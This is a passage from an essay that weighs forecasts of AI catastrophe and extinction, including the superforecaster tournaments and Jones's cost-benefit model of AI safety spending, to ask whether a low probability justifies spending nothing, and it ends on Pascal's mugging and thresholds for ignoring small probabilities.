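| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results are closer to one surprise than to four, because they all depended on progress in language models, which was faster than people expected. Events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen, so if these were the only misses, it would be reasonable to put them down to bad luck.

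Later evidence mostly points the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI more than experts had. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In the first LEAP report, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey had expected an achievement of that kind around 2054.

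Forecasters did better on AI's wider effects. Todd notes that most of them didn't expect large changes in GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

Superforecasters have also changed their views. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters now also give a higher probability than experts to the smaller harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage), 70% against 62%. The 0.38% forecast from 2022 predates this shift, so it may not reflect what superforecasters now think of AI risk.

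The superforecasters did worse than the experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the other questions covered such different subjects. The errors ran the other way on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters didn't underestimate new technology in general.

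The typical participant also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. Skeptics can fairly take some comfort from this, because predicting that nothing dramatic would happen worked well for most of the questions, though it worked very badly for those about AI.

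The institute found that the correlations between people's skill at short-range forecasting and their estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. An earlier result had favoured the low forecasts, since the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, but that may only show that they were good at judging what other people thought.

### Does underestimating AI mean underestimating the danger?

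A forecast of catastrophe can be split into two parts:

*chance of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes dangerously capable in time × chance of catastrophe if it does*

Suppose two superforecasters both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%. One thinks there is a 10% chance of dangerously capable AI this century and a 3.8% chance of extinction if it arrives. The other thinks such AI is 95% likely but has only a 0.4% chance of killing everyone. If both learned that it was certain to arrive, the first should move to 3.8%, ten times the original forecast, and the second only to 0.4%. The tournament's errors in forecasting AI progress are therefore a serious problem for the first forecast and almost irrelevant to the second.

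Many superforecasters now seem closer to the second. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster in LEAP gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform nearly all professionals at desk work. If they still think extinction is very unlikely, it's because they expect people to keep control or recover, and we can't learn much from a mathematics benchmark about whether people will.

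The two parts overlap, though, because the speed of progress also affects the second. LEAP's experts thought that rapid progress would leave governments and companies less time to adapt. Their median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and for 2030 it is more than twelve times as high (1% against 0.08%). Misjudging the speed of AI progress therefore matters most for short-range forecasts, which are the ones used for budgeting. If the example memo's 0.1% was based on slow progress and rose in the same proportion under rapid progress, it would become 1.25%, just above the 1% at which the programme breaks even.

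The same caution applies to high estimates of the danger from people who predicted AI progress well. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted the course of AI years in advance. The technical predictions held up well, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone. Whether it does will depend heavily on how governments, companies and the public react, where his record is much weaker.

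### The missing reference class

A forecaster usually starts from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor rank forecasts by how good their reference classes are. For a coin toss, past tosses are an excellent guide. For car accidents, the estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts. For Greece leaving the euro, a forecaster could have looked at failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements or forced currency changes, and each would have suggested a different probability.

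To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, people have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these tell us anything about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This seems right as a criticism of the numerical estimates, and it weakens low estimates as much as high ones. The lack of a precedent doesn't support a low estimate, because the first disaster caused by any new technology has no precedent either.

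The problem is less severe for the smaller harms that safety spending also prevents. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. LEAP's median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Those forecasts start from recorded losses, and we can check them in 2031.

### Why a track record can't settle it

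Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters, F and G, to show how hard it would be to find out who is good at forecasting rare events and whose number for AI we should therefore trust. F and G answer long lists of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities, and F always reports them, but G never goes below 1%. If the truth is one in a million, G still says 1%, so G's forecasts are useless for judging very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before we could be 95% sure that F had the better score.

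The calculation runs roughly as follows, using the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

1. G differs from F only when the true probability is under 1%, which is 1% of the questions.
2. On those questions G loses very little. Usually the event doesn't happen, and a forecaster who gave "no" 99% scores almost as well as one who gave it 99.9%. The average loss is of the order of 0.01.
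3. Averaged over all the questions, F's lead is therefore of the order of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.
4. Luck has a much larger effect. The variance of the score on one question is about 0.1, so over *N* questions luck typically moves the average by √(0.1 ÷ *N*).
5. With 10 million questions, luck is still as large as F's lead. It takes on the order of a hundred million for the lead to stand out.

With the Brier score, which uses squared error, F's lead is about a hundred times smaller, and the answer is on the order of a trillion.

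These totals assume that F and G answer different questions, so their luck is separate. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel and around 100,000 questions would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, and about five of these events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. A large enough tournament made up entirely of rare events could therefore detect G's error. But the 2022 tournament has produced 38 answers on all subjects combined, and its organisers list better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among their open problems in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*.

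The tournament would also have to be about events other than AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that we wouldn't believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if that person had a superb record of forecasting elections. Skill at forecasting rare floods or coups might carry over to AI catastrophe just as poorly. AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that researchers also don't yet know how well that success carries over to unusual ones.

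A company would also learn almost nothing about which estimate was right from five years without the catastrophe. The chance of five such years is 99.9% if the memo's event has a 0.1% chance of happening in that time, and 99% if the true figure is 1%.

### Reasons to think the estimates are too high or too low

Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of AI extinction are probably too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, which makes it easy to imagine AI going very wrong. In the AI safety community, a high estimate can show commitment. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. And since there is so little evidence to change anyone's mind, people tend to keep the beliefs they started with.

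The tournament partly supports this. A commenter on the announcement quotes the report as saying that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. Another commenter notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, so those who remained may have been unusually interested in human extinction. This is a stronger objection to the experts' 3% forecast than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

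*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid answers close to zero. This is partly because, if the true probability is 0.01%, an estimate has far more room to be too high than too low. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 10,000", their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had tested this. Even a much smaller effect could lower a forecast from 3% to 0.03%.

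Narayanan and Kapoor's last reason is that scoring gives unsure forecasters a reason to answer towards the high end of their range. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 1%. This doesn't distort a budget much, since expected loss is also calculated from the average. And the penalty gives forecasters no reason to avoid answering zero for extinction, since nobody would be left to apply it.

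In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside. They argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, and those people cite high estimates. In a budget meeting, someone who cites a low estimate as a reason not to spend should, by the same logic, have to show that it isn't too low.

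The low forecasts could be unreliable for several reasons. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and any whose low number depended on slow progress should have raised it by now. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that looked at most two years ahead, where expecting little change is usually right, but that habit may make them less accurate about a new technology over 75 years. A low forecast may already assume that others will do a lot of safety work. It may also leave out the chance that the forecaster's way of thinking about AI is mistaken, and the people who quote it may have an interest in a low number.

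No one can calculate the net effect of these biases. The arguments that the forecasts are too high seem stronger for the surveys of AI researchers, and the arguments that they are too low seem stronger for the superforecasters of 2022. The risk of extinction this century could be a few tenths of a percent or several percent.

Extinction forecasts don't suit the example memo, because the event it considers costs $100 billion on average and extinction would cost vastly more. LEAP's smaller harm event, at about 18% over five years, is closer, but it covers the whole world and includes accidents with as few as 50 deaths. If one in twenty such events cost around $100 billion, and a third of those came from this company's systems, the memo's probability would be 0.3% and the programme would still cost more than three times its expected benefit. If one in four cost that much, the probability would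 be 1.5% and the programme would be worth $300 million, against a cost of $200 million.

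## How low must the probability be before spending nothing is right?

In one economic calculation for the United States, the break-even probability of extinction by AI is about 0.3% per decade, so a government that put the chance below that would be right to spend nothing. But the calculation seems to undercount the cost of the spending by a factor of ten, and correcting this raises the break-even probability to between 2.4% and 3.3%. The result also depends on a guess about how much the spending would reduce the risk. If the first $10 billion would remove a tenth of the risk, it would be worth spending even at a probability of 0.003%.

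### Covid-19 and the price of a life

The calculation comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Jones (2025). Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity during the pandemic. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as the mortality risk from Covid-19, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce it might be worthwhile.

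He admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Four percent of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If that sacrifice saved 0.3% of the population, the country paid about $1.1 million for each life saved, which is surprisingly low.

US agencies use a figure about nine times higher, which economists call the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

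### How Jones's model works

In the model, one person stands for the whole population and makes a single choice. The person has an income *y*, spends part of it, *x*, on reducing the risk from AI, and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of *T* years (ten in the baseline), AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and survivors enjoy the rest of a normal life. The person chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

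*u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV*

Here *u* is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(*x*) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, *V* is the value of the person's remaining life, and β discounts the future by 1% a year. Spending more reduces consumption now but improves the odds of survival. The baseline gives no weight to future generations and assumes that the spending doesn't slow AI down.

Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk like this:

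*δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)*

Jones sets the chance of extinction with no spending, δ₀, at 1%. Spending can remove only a share φ of that chance, one half in the baseline, so no budget can reduce it below 0.5%. The parameter α determines how fast the removable part shrinks as spending rises. Jones chooses α so that spending a year's GDP removes half of that part, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.75%.

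The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much satisfaction now as it is expected to save later. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, that point is where:

*s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × chance of extinction × value of life*

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the chance of catastrophe falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of average US consumption, which is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years. For a first, cautious estimate, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% chance of catastrophe, which gives spending of 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP.

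In the full model, the best level of spending is much higher, at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, mainly because effectiveness comes out at 0.275 instead of 0.01. The spending lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If the chance starts at 0.5%, the best level is 8.3% of GDP.

### When the best budget is zero

If the risk is small enough, even the first dollar costs more than its expected benefit. In Jones's model, that happens when:

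*α × φ × δ₀ × value of life < 1*

To find the break-even probability, we put in the baseline values and solve for δ₀:

1. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones cuts the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, that is about 120 years of consumption.
2. The removable share φ is 0.5.
3. Jones approximates α as 5, which is half the removable risk per year of GDP, multiplied by ten years. The condition becomes 5 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 120 < 1, so spending nothing is right when δ₀ is below about 0.33%.
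4. The exact value of α is 6.93 (ten times the natural logarithm of 2), which gives about 0.24%.

The exact figure is better because the approximation works well only when spending is much less effective. The best budget rises steeply just above the break-even point. In the published model, it is already about 5% of GDP a year at a risk of 0.38%.

### A tenfold undercount of the cost

These figures seem to contain a unit error. In setting α, Jones correctly treats one year's GDP as a tenth of the income available over the ten-year period, so spending 15.8% of GDP throughout the period costs about 1.6 years' GDP. But he values life at 180 times *one* year's consumption. He therefore counts the benefit of ten years of safety work but only one year of lost consumption.

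We can check this without the model. Spending 1.6 years' GDP costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the chance of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. In slides from August 2025, Jones says spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth $25,000 per person, and the spending costs about $85,000.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, doesn't raise this problem and finds the case for significant investment hard to dispute. But the arithmetic uses only Jones's own numbers. This is what happens to his results if the model counts the cost of every year:

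| Assumption | Best yearly spending, as published | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1% risk) | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | about 5% |

The best budget is zero in all eleven of Jones's published cases that ignore future generations. The break-even probability rises tenfold, to between 2.4% and 3.3% per decade. Large spending is still justified if the danger is greater than he assumed. At a 5% risk over the decade, the best budget in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year.

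In January 2026, Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His modelling pointed to at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. With the cost counted in full, it would take a risk of about 2.6% per decade to justify spending that much.

### Testing the superforecasters' estimate

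The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 is 0.38%. Spread evenly over nearly eight decades, that risk is about 0.05% per decade, a fifth of the lower of the two published break-even figures. If all of it fell in the coming decade, it would be just above both figures, and some spending would be worthwhile.

The risk probably won't be spread evenly over the century, but a government would have to believe that at least 63% of it falls in the next ten years to reach the 0.24% figure, and 88% to reach 0.33%. Comparing the century's 0.38% directly with a ten-year break-even figure would mix time spans. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) finds this mistake often in arguments for reducing existential risk.

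With the cost corrected, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far too low to justify the spending, even if all of that risk falls in one decade. The AI experts' median of 3% by 2100 would exceed the lower corrected threshold only if about four fifths of the risk fell in one decade. So a government that accepts the superforecasters' estimate, counts only people alive today and believes Jones's assumptions about effectiveness should not pay for the kind of programme he describes.

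Jones's δ₀ is the risk with no safety work at all, but the forecasters presumably expected some. Adjusting for this raises the estimated risk and so favours spending. If they assumed that other people's safety work would remove four fifths of the risk, 0.05% per decade corresponds to a δ₀ of about 0.25%. That just reaches the lower published figure but is still a tenth of the corrected one.

### Why the 33% of zero-spending cases isn't a one-in-three chance

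Jones doesn't know the true values of his inputs, so he also ran the model 10 million times with random ones. The initial risk varied between 0% and 2%, the removable share between 0% and 100%, the value of life between $5 million and $15 million, and the length of the period between 5 and 20 years. Effectiveness also varied widely. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%.

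The imaginary planner, who knows the true inputs in each run before choosing a budget, would spend nothing in 33% of the runs. This doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that the government should spend nothing, because a real government has to choose one budget without knowing which run it is in. It should therefore compare the cost of a dollar with the dollar's *average* benefit over all the runs.

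With Jones's published units, the first dollar returns about $6 on average. It is wasted or returns too little in a third of the runs, but the other runs more than make up for that. Similarly, if a house has a 1% chance of burning down, its owner doesn't have a 99% chance of being wrong to buy fire insurance. The 8.1% figure is also not the best single budget, because it averages the budgets chosen by planners who each knew something different.

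Correcting the units changes the answer here too, because the first dollar then returns only about 50 cents on average. By a rough calculation, the best budget is then zero in more than 80% of the runs. But if the initial risk can be anywhere from 0% to 10%, a range Jones also tried, the first dollar returns about $2.60. A government that can't rule out a risk of several percent should therefore spend something, even though the best budget may be zero in most of the runs.

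### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use the same government method and reach a more favourable answer. They consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their calculation runs:

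1. The package costs less than $400 billion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population. If Americans face the same danger as everyone else, the package saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
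4. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the life-years it saves belong to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. Adding a higher value of life and a lower discount rate raises the ratio above 20.

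Shulman and Thornley chose cautious numbers for everything except, perhaps, the most important one, which is how much the package would lower the chance of catastrophe. It breaks even if it lowers that chance by about 0.06 percentage points, and nobody has measured whether it would do even that. They claim that, across an enormous number of worlds like ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand, and they call this a low bar. It may be low if the total danger is about 1.85% per decade, as they estimate from figures by the philosopher Toby Ord, because the package then has to remove only about a thirtieth of the danger to break even. Ord's figures include a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, which is 26 times the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100.

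AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's itemised costs of about $320 billion, nearly all of which is for pandemics. Someone who thinks AI is harmless could still support the rest of the package.

### How much safety does a dollar buy?

The two calculations differ most in how much they assume a given sum can reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points costs about a third of a year's GDP, or $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to achieve the same reduction, though through a package of measures against three dangers. In Gan's scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, a lab that devoted all its computing power to safety research could halve the danger from its models in 2.9 months. Anthropic spends about $10 billion a quarter on computing, so this guess is thousands of times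 more optimistic than Jones's.

The three estimates don't cover quite the same thing, since Gan's applies to a single lab during a period of very fast progress, when its own models could be doing much of the research. But the estimates differ so much that the choice between them can determine whether spending nothing is right, regardless of the forecast. Gan's results are sensitive to the guess too. If safety research is half as productive as his scenario assumes, no policy lets a regulator both keep the monthly risk under a ceiling and delay AI by no more than a year.

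Jones's formula probably makes enormous programmes look too effective and small ones not effective enough. In his baseline, after the country has spent $3 trillion, the next dollar is still 93% as effective as the first. No real research field works like that. A few billion dollars could pay for the most obvious experiments and most of the qualified researchers who want the work, while the last few hundred billion might mainly raise salaries. Jones's baseline spending comes to almost $5 trillion a year. According to Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, AI investment of all kinds was only about 1% of US GDP, so the safety budget would have been about sixteen times as large as all AI investment.

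It is more useful to ask about particular programmes. At $10 million per life, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. Without discounting, the break-even chance of extinction over the decade is:

| Total cost over the decade | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.0006% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.006% |
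| $3.1 trillion (1% of GDP a year) | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

At the superforecasters' probability of 0.05% per decade, eliminating the danger would be worth about $1.6 trillion to Americans alive today. Spending 1% of GDP a year would therefore be a mistake even if it made AI perfectly safe. But $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed 0.6% of the danger, or about 2% under Shulman and Thornley's more cautious valuations. Jones concludes in his August 2025 slides that it is "straightforward" to justify $100 billion, but at 0.05% that is true only if the money removes at least 6% of the danger.

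As in the example memo, a low forecast can justify rejecting a huge programme but not a small one, unless the small one would do almost nothing to reduce the risk. Someone who cites a 0.05% chance of extinction as a reason to spend nothing is in effect claiming that even the best $10 billion of safety work would remove less than about 1/160 of the risk. They may be right, but they need evidence about how much safety research would reduce the risk, which a forecast of extinction doesn't provide.

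### Can we price extinction one life at a time?

Both calculations treat extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier and Lashkari each question this. The agencies' figure comes from people's choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and few of those people were thinking about human extinction.

Chevalier tests the assumption on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, US efforts to find and deflect them cost about $3 billion and lowered the chance that an impact would devastate the United States by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of what Jones uses. If $0.75 million were the right value, every break-even probability in this section would be ten times higher.

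But low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that people care little about extinction. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% opposed it. She suggests the public may struggle to judge whether the government spends enough on such small risks. Countries can also free-ride, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

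Free-riding matters for AI because a safety method that prevents extinction also protects people who didn't pay for it. Shulman and Thornley describe a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is too expensive for the United States alone but would be worthwhile if several countries shared the cost. The break-even probability is therefore lower for a coalition than for any of its members acting alone. A single company gets even less of the benefit, so its own break-even probability is higher still.

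Adding up the value of individual lives may also understate the loss from a catastrophe. The sum leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and Jones's published result nearly doubles when he counts just one future generation. It also gives no value to avoiding outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. On the other hand, AI isn't the only possible catastrophe. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that even if averting each of several catastrophes is worth its cost, averting all of them may not be. This matters little for a $10 billion programme, but a country that spent 15.8% of GDP on AI safety would have much less left for preventing pandemics and nuclear war.

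### What if safety work slows AI down?

In Jones's model, AI arrives on the same date however much people spend on safety. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect the development of AI, which could bring large benefits. A proposal that delayed AI would postpone those benefits, so the loss from the delay should count against it.

Economists disagree widely about how much risk those benefits could justify. Jones's slides describe an earlier thought experiment in which AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. If each doubling of income is equally valuable, people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, the acceptable chance falls to 2% or less, but it rises to about 25% if AI would also halve death rates.

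Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get an even wider range. They compare a world without transformative AI with one whose economy grows by 30% a year but which faces a chance of immediate extinction. In their preferred example, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is about 0.28% (one passage gives 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028). It rises to 45% under a less cautious assumption about the value of extra income and falls to about 0.001% under a more cautious one.

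These figures all compare having AI with never having it. A delay would sacrifice much less, but the loss could still outweigh a small risk. Shulman and Thornley project that about 6.5% of Americans alive today will die of other causes over the next decade, or roughly 0.65% a year. If AI could halve that rate as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean additional deaths equal to about 0.3% of the population. To save as many lives, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points. That is nearly all of the risk the superforecasters estimate for the century, so a delay could hardly be worthwhile by this measure. If the risk were 5%, the delay would only have to remove about a sixteenth of it.

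The assumptions in this comparison favor AI. Nobody knows whether AI will halve death rates, and it is unlikely to do so immediately. Also, most people who die in a given year are old, so they lose fewer years of life than the average victim of an extinction would.

A lab can also do more safety work without delaying its research if it takes the computing power from customer services. In Gan's scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months of very fast progress. Slowing the research as well, with the same loss of services, lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point when it starts at 75%, and Gan finds the same when it starts at 25%. The benefits of faster AI are therefore a good argument against a pause when the risk is low, but a much weaker argument against safety work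 that uses computing power taken from customers.

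## Can a probability be so small that it should be ignored?

A break-even calculation gives weight to every probability, however small. People who use the threshold form of the low-probability argument instead treat any probability below a certain threshold as zero. Proposed thresholds range from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 2 quadrillion. Most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are above all of these thresholds, but the probability that a particular budget prevents the catastrophe can be much smaller.

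### Pascal's mugging

Suppose one charity will certainly save one life, and another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives on average, so a donor who maximises expected value picks it. The philosopher Petra Kosonen points out in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that, by the same reasoning, this donor should also choose a charity with a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives over the first charity. That choice will almost certainly save nobody, and the person the first charity would have saved will die.

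*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a story. An unarmed mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Blaise Pascal a reward for his wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the man can and will keep such a promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which is an expected gain of 100 days in exchange for a wallet worth about one. Pascal is committed to maximising expected value, so he hands it over. A lower probability wouldn't have changed his decision, because the mugger could have promised more. Pascal would have been safe only if the probability he assigned had fallen as fast as the promised reward grew.

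Philosophers call the view that Pascal should pay *fanaticism*. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it roughly like this:

*For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that getting V with probability ε is better than getting v for certain.*

The same reasoning applies to losses. If a possible disaster is bad enough, a fanatic will pay any finite amount to remove even the smallest chance of it. Someone who rejects an AI safety budget as "Pascal's mugging" is accusing its supporters of reasoning this way.

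### The case for a threshold

The obvious way out is to ignore very small probabilities. As Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, recount, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, lists three later attempts to say how small is small enough:

- The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. In his day, this was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people ignored.
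- The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. A 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours was higher than a 37-year-old's by this amount, and Condorcet thought that nobody would lose sleep over the difference.
- The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks that people can reasonably choose different thresholds.

The two older figures come from risks over a single day, so they don't apply directly to a five-year budget. A man with a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each day has about a 17% chance of dying within five years, which no reasonable person would ignore.

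Monton's main argument is that we only live once. People often defend expected value as a long-run policy, since the average result of many independent gambles almost certainly ends up close to the expected value, but nobody lives long enough for bets at 1 in a quadrillion to average out. Wilkinson accepts that this has some force for choices about your own life, but thinks it is weaker for moral choices, because countless people make them and the results average out across everyone. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want a long series of decisions to be made by expected value. These replies work well for a government that manages thousands of separate hazards, but less well for human extinction, which can happen only once and would end the series.

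Everyone agrees that we may ignore an outcome with a probability of zero. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that we may also ignore outcomes whose probability is very close to zero, because people can't calculate with unlimited precision and any sensible rule must therefore allow a margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of its own. If we may ignore anything below ε, we may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Smith himself seems to prefer a margin that varies from case to case. When a decision has only a limited number of possible outcomes, the margin can be smaller than the probability of the least likely one, so none of them can be ignored. His argument therefore doesn't help someone who wants to dismiss one risk from a short list of AI risks.

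Many people reject fanaticism because it seems absurd. Wilkinson doesn't trust that reaction, because people also ignore risks that are not small. In one study, many respondents thought that an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The programme in the example memo breaks even at exactly 1%, so a manager with the same habit could dismiss a risk large enough to justify the programme's cost.

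### What goes wrong with thresholds

Any threshold leaves some fanatical choices in place. Bostrom's Pascal could use Monton's threshold to keep his wallet, because he put the chance that the mugger had magical powers and would keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, a fifth of the threshold. But he put the chance that the mugger had magical powers at 1 in a quadrillion, which is twice the threshold. If he had also been sure that a mugger with such powers would keep his word, he would have had to hand over his wallet.

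A more practical difficulty is that whether a probability is small enough to ignore depends on how people divide up the outcomes. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game in which someone picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large number, and you receive that many dollars. If the largest number is 20,000, you win about $10,000 on average and have almost no chance of losing a dollar. But each result has a probability of about 1 in 20,000, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each result separately would ignore them all and see no reason to play.

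Budget planners could remove a real danger from their calculation in the same way, by describing it in more detail. If they split the memo's 0.1% chance into twenty equally likely routes to disaster, each route has a chance of 1 in 20,000, which is small enough to ignore under such a rule.

Beckstead and Thomas propose a repair they call *tail discounting*. The planner ranks the outcomes from worst to best, then ignores only the extreme ends, up to the threshold probability at each end, except to break ties. It no longer matters how finely the planner divides the outcomes. With Buffon's threshold, a planner would ignore the worst 0.01% of possibilities, so nine tenths of the memo's 0.1% would still count.

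Small risks also add up. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. That is below Buffon's threshold, but someone who did it daily for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of serious injury. Monton and Smith both answer that people should judge similar choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this to seatbelts, where the relevant chance is about 1 in 100 over a lifetime rather than the tiny chance for a single trip.

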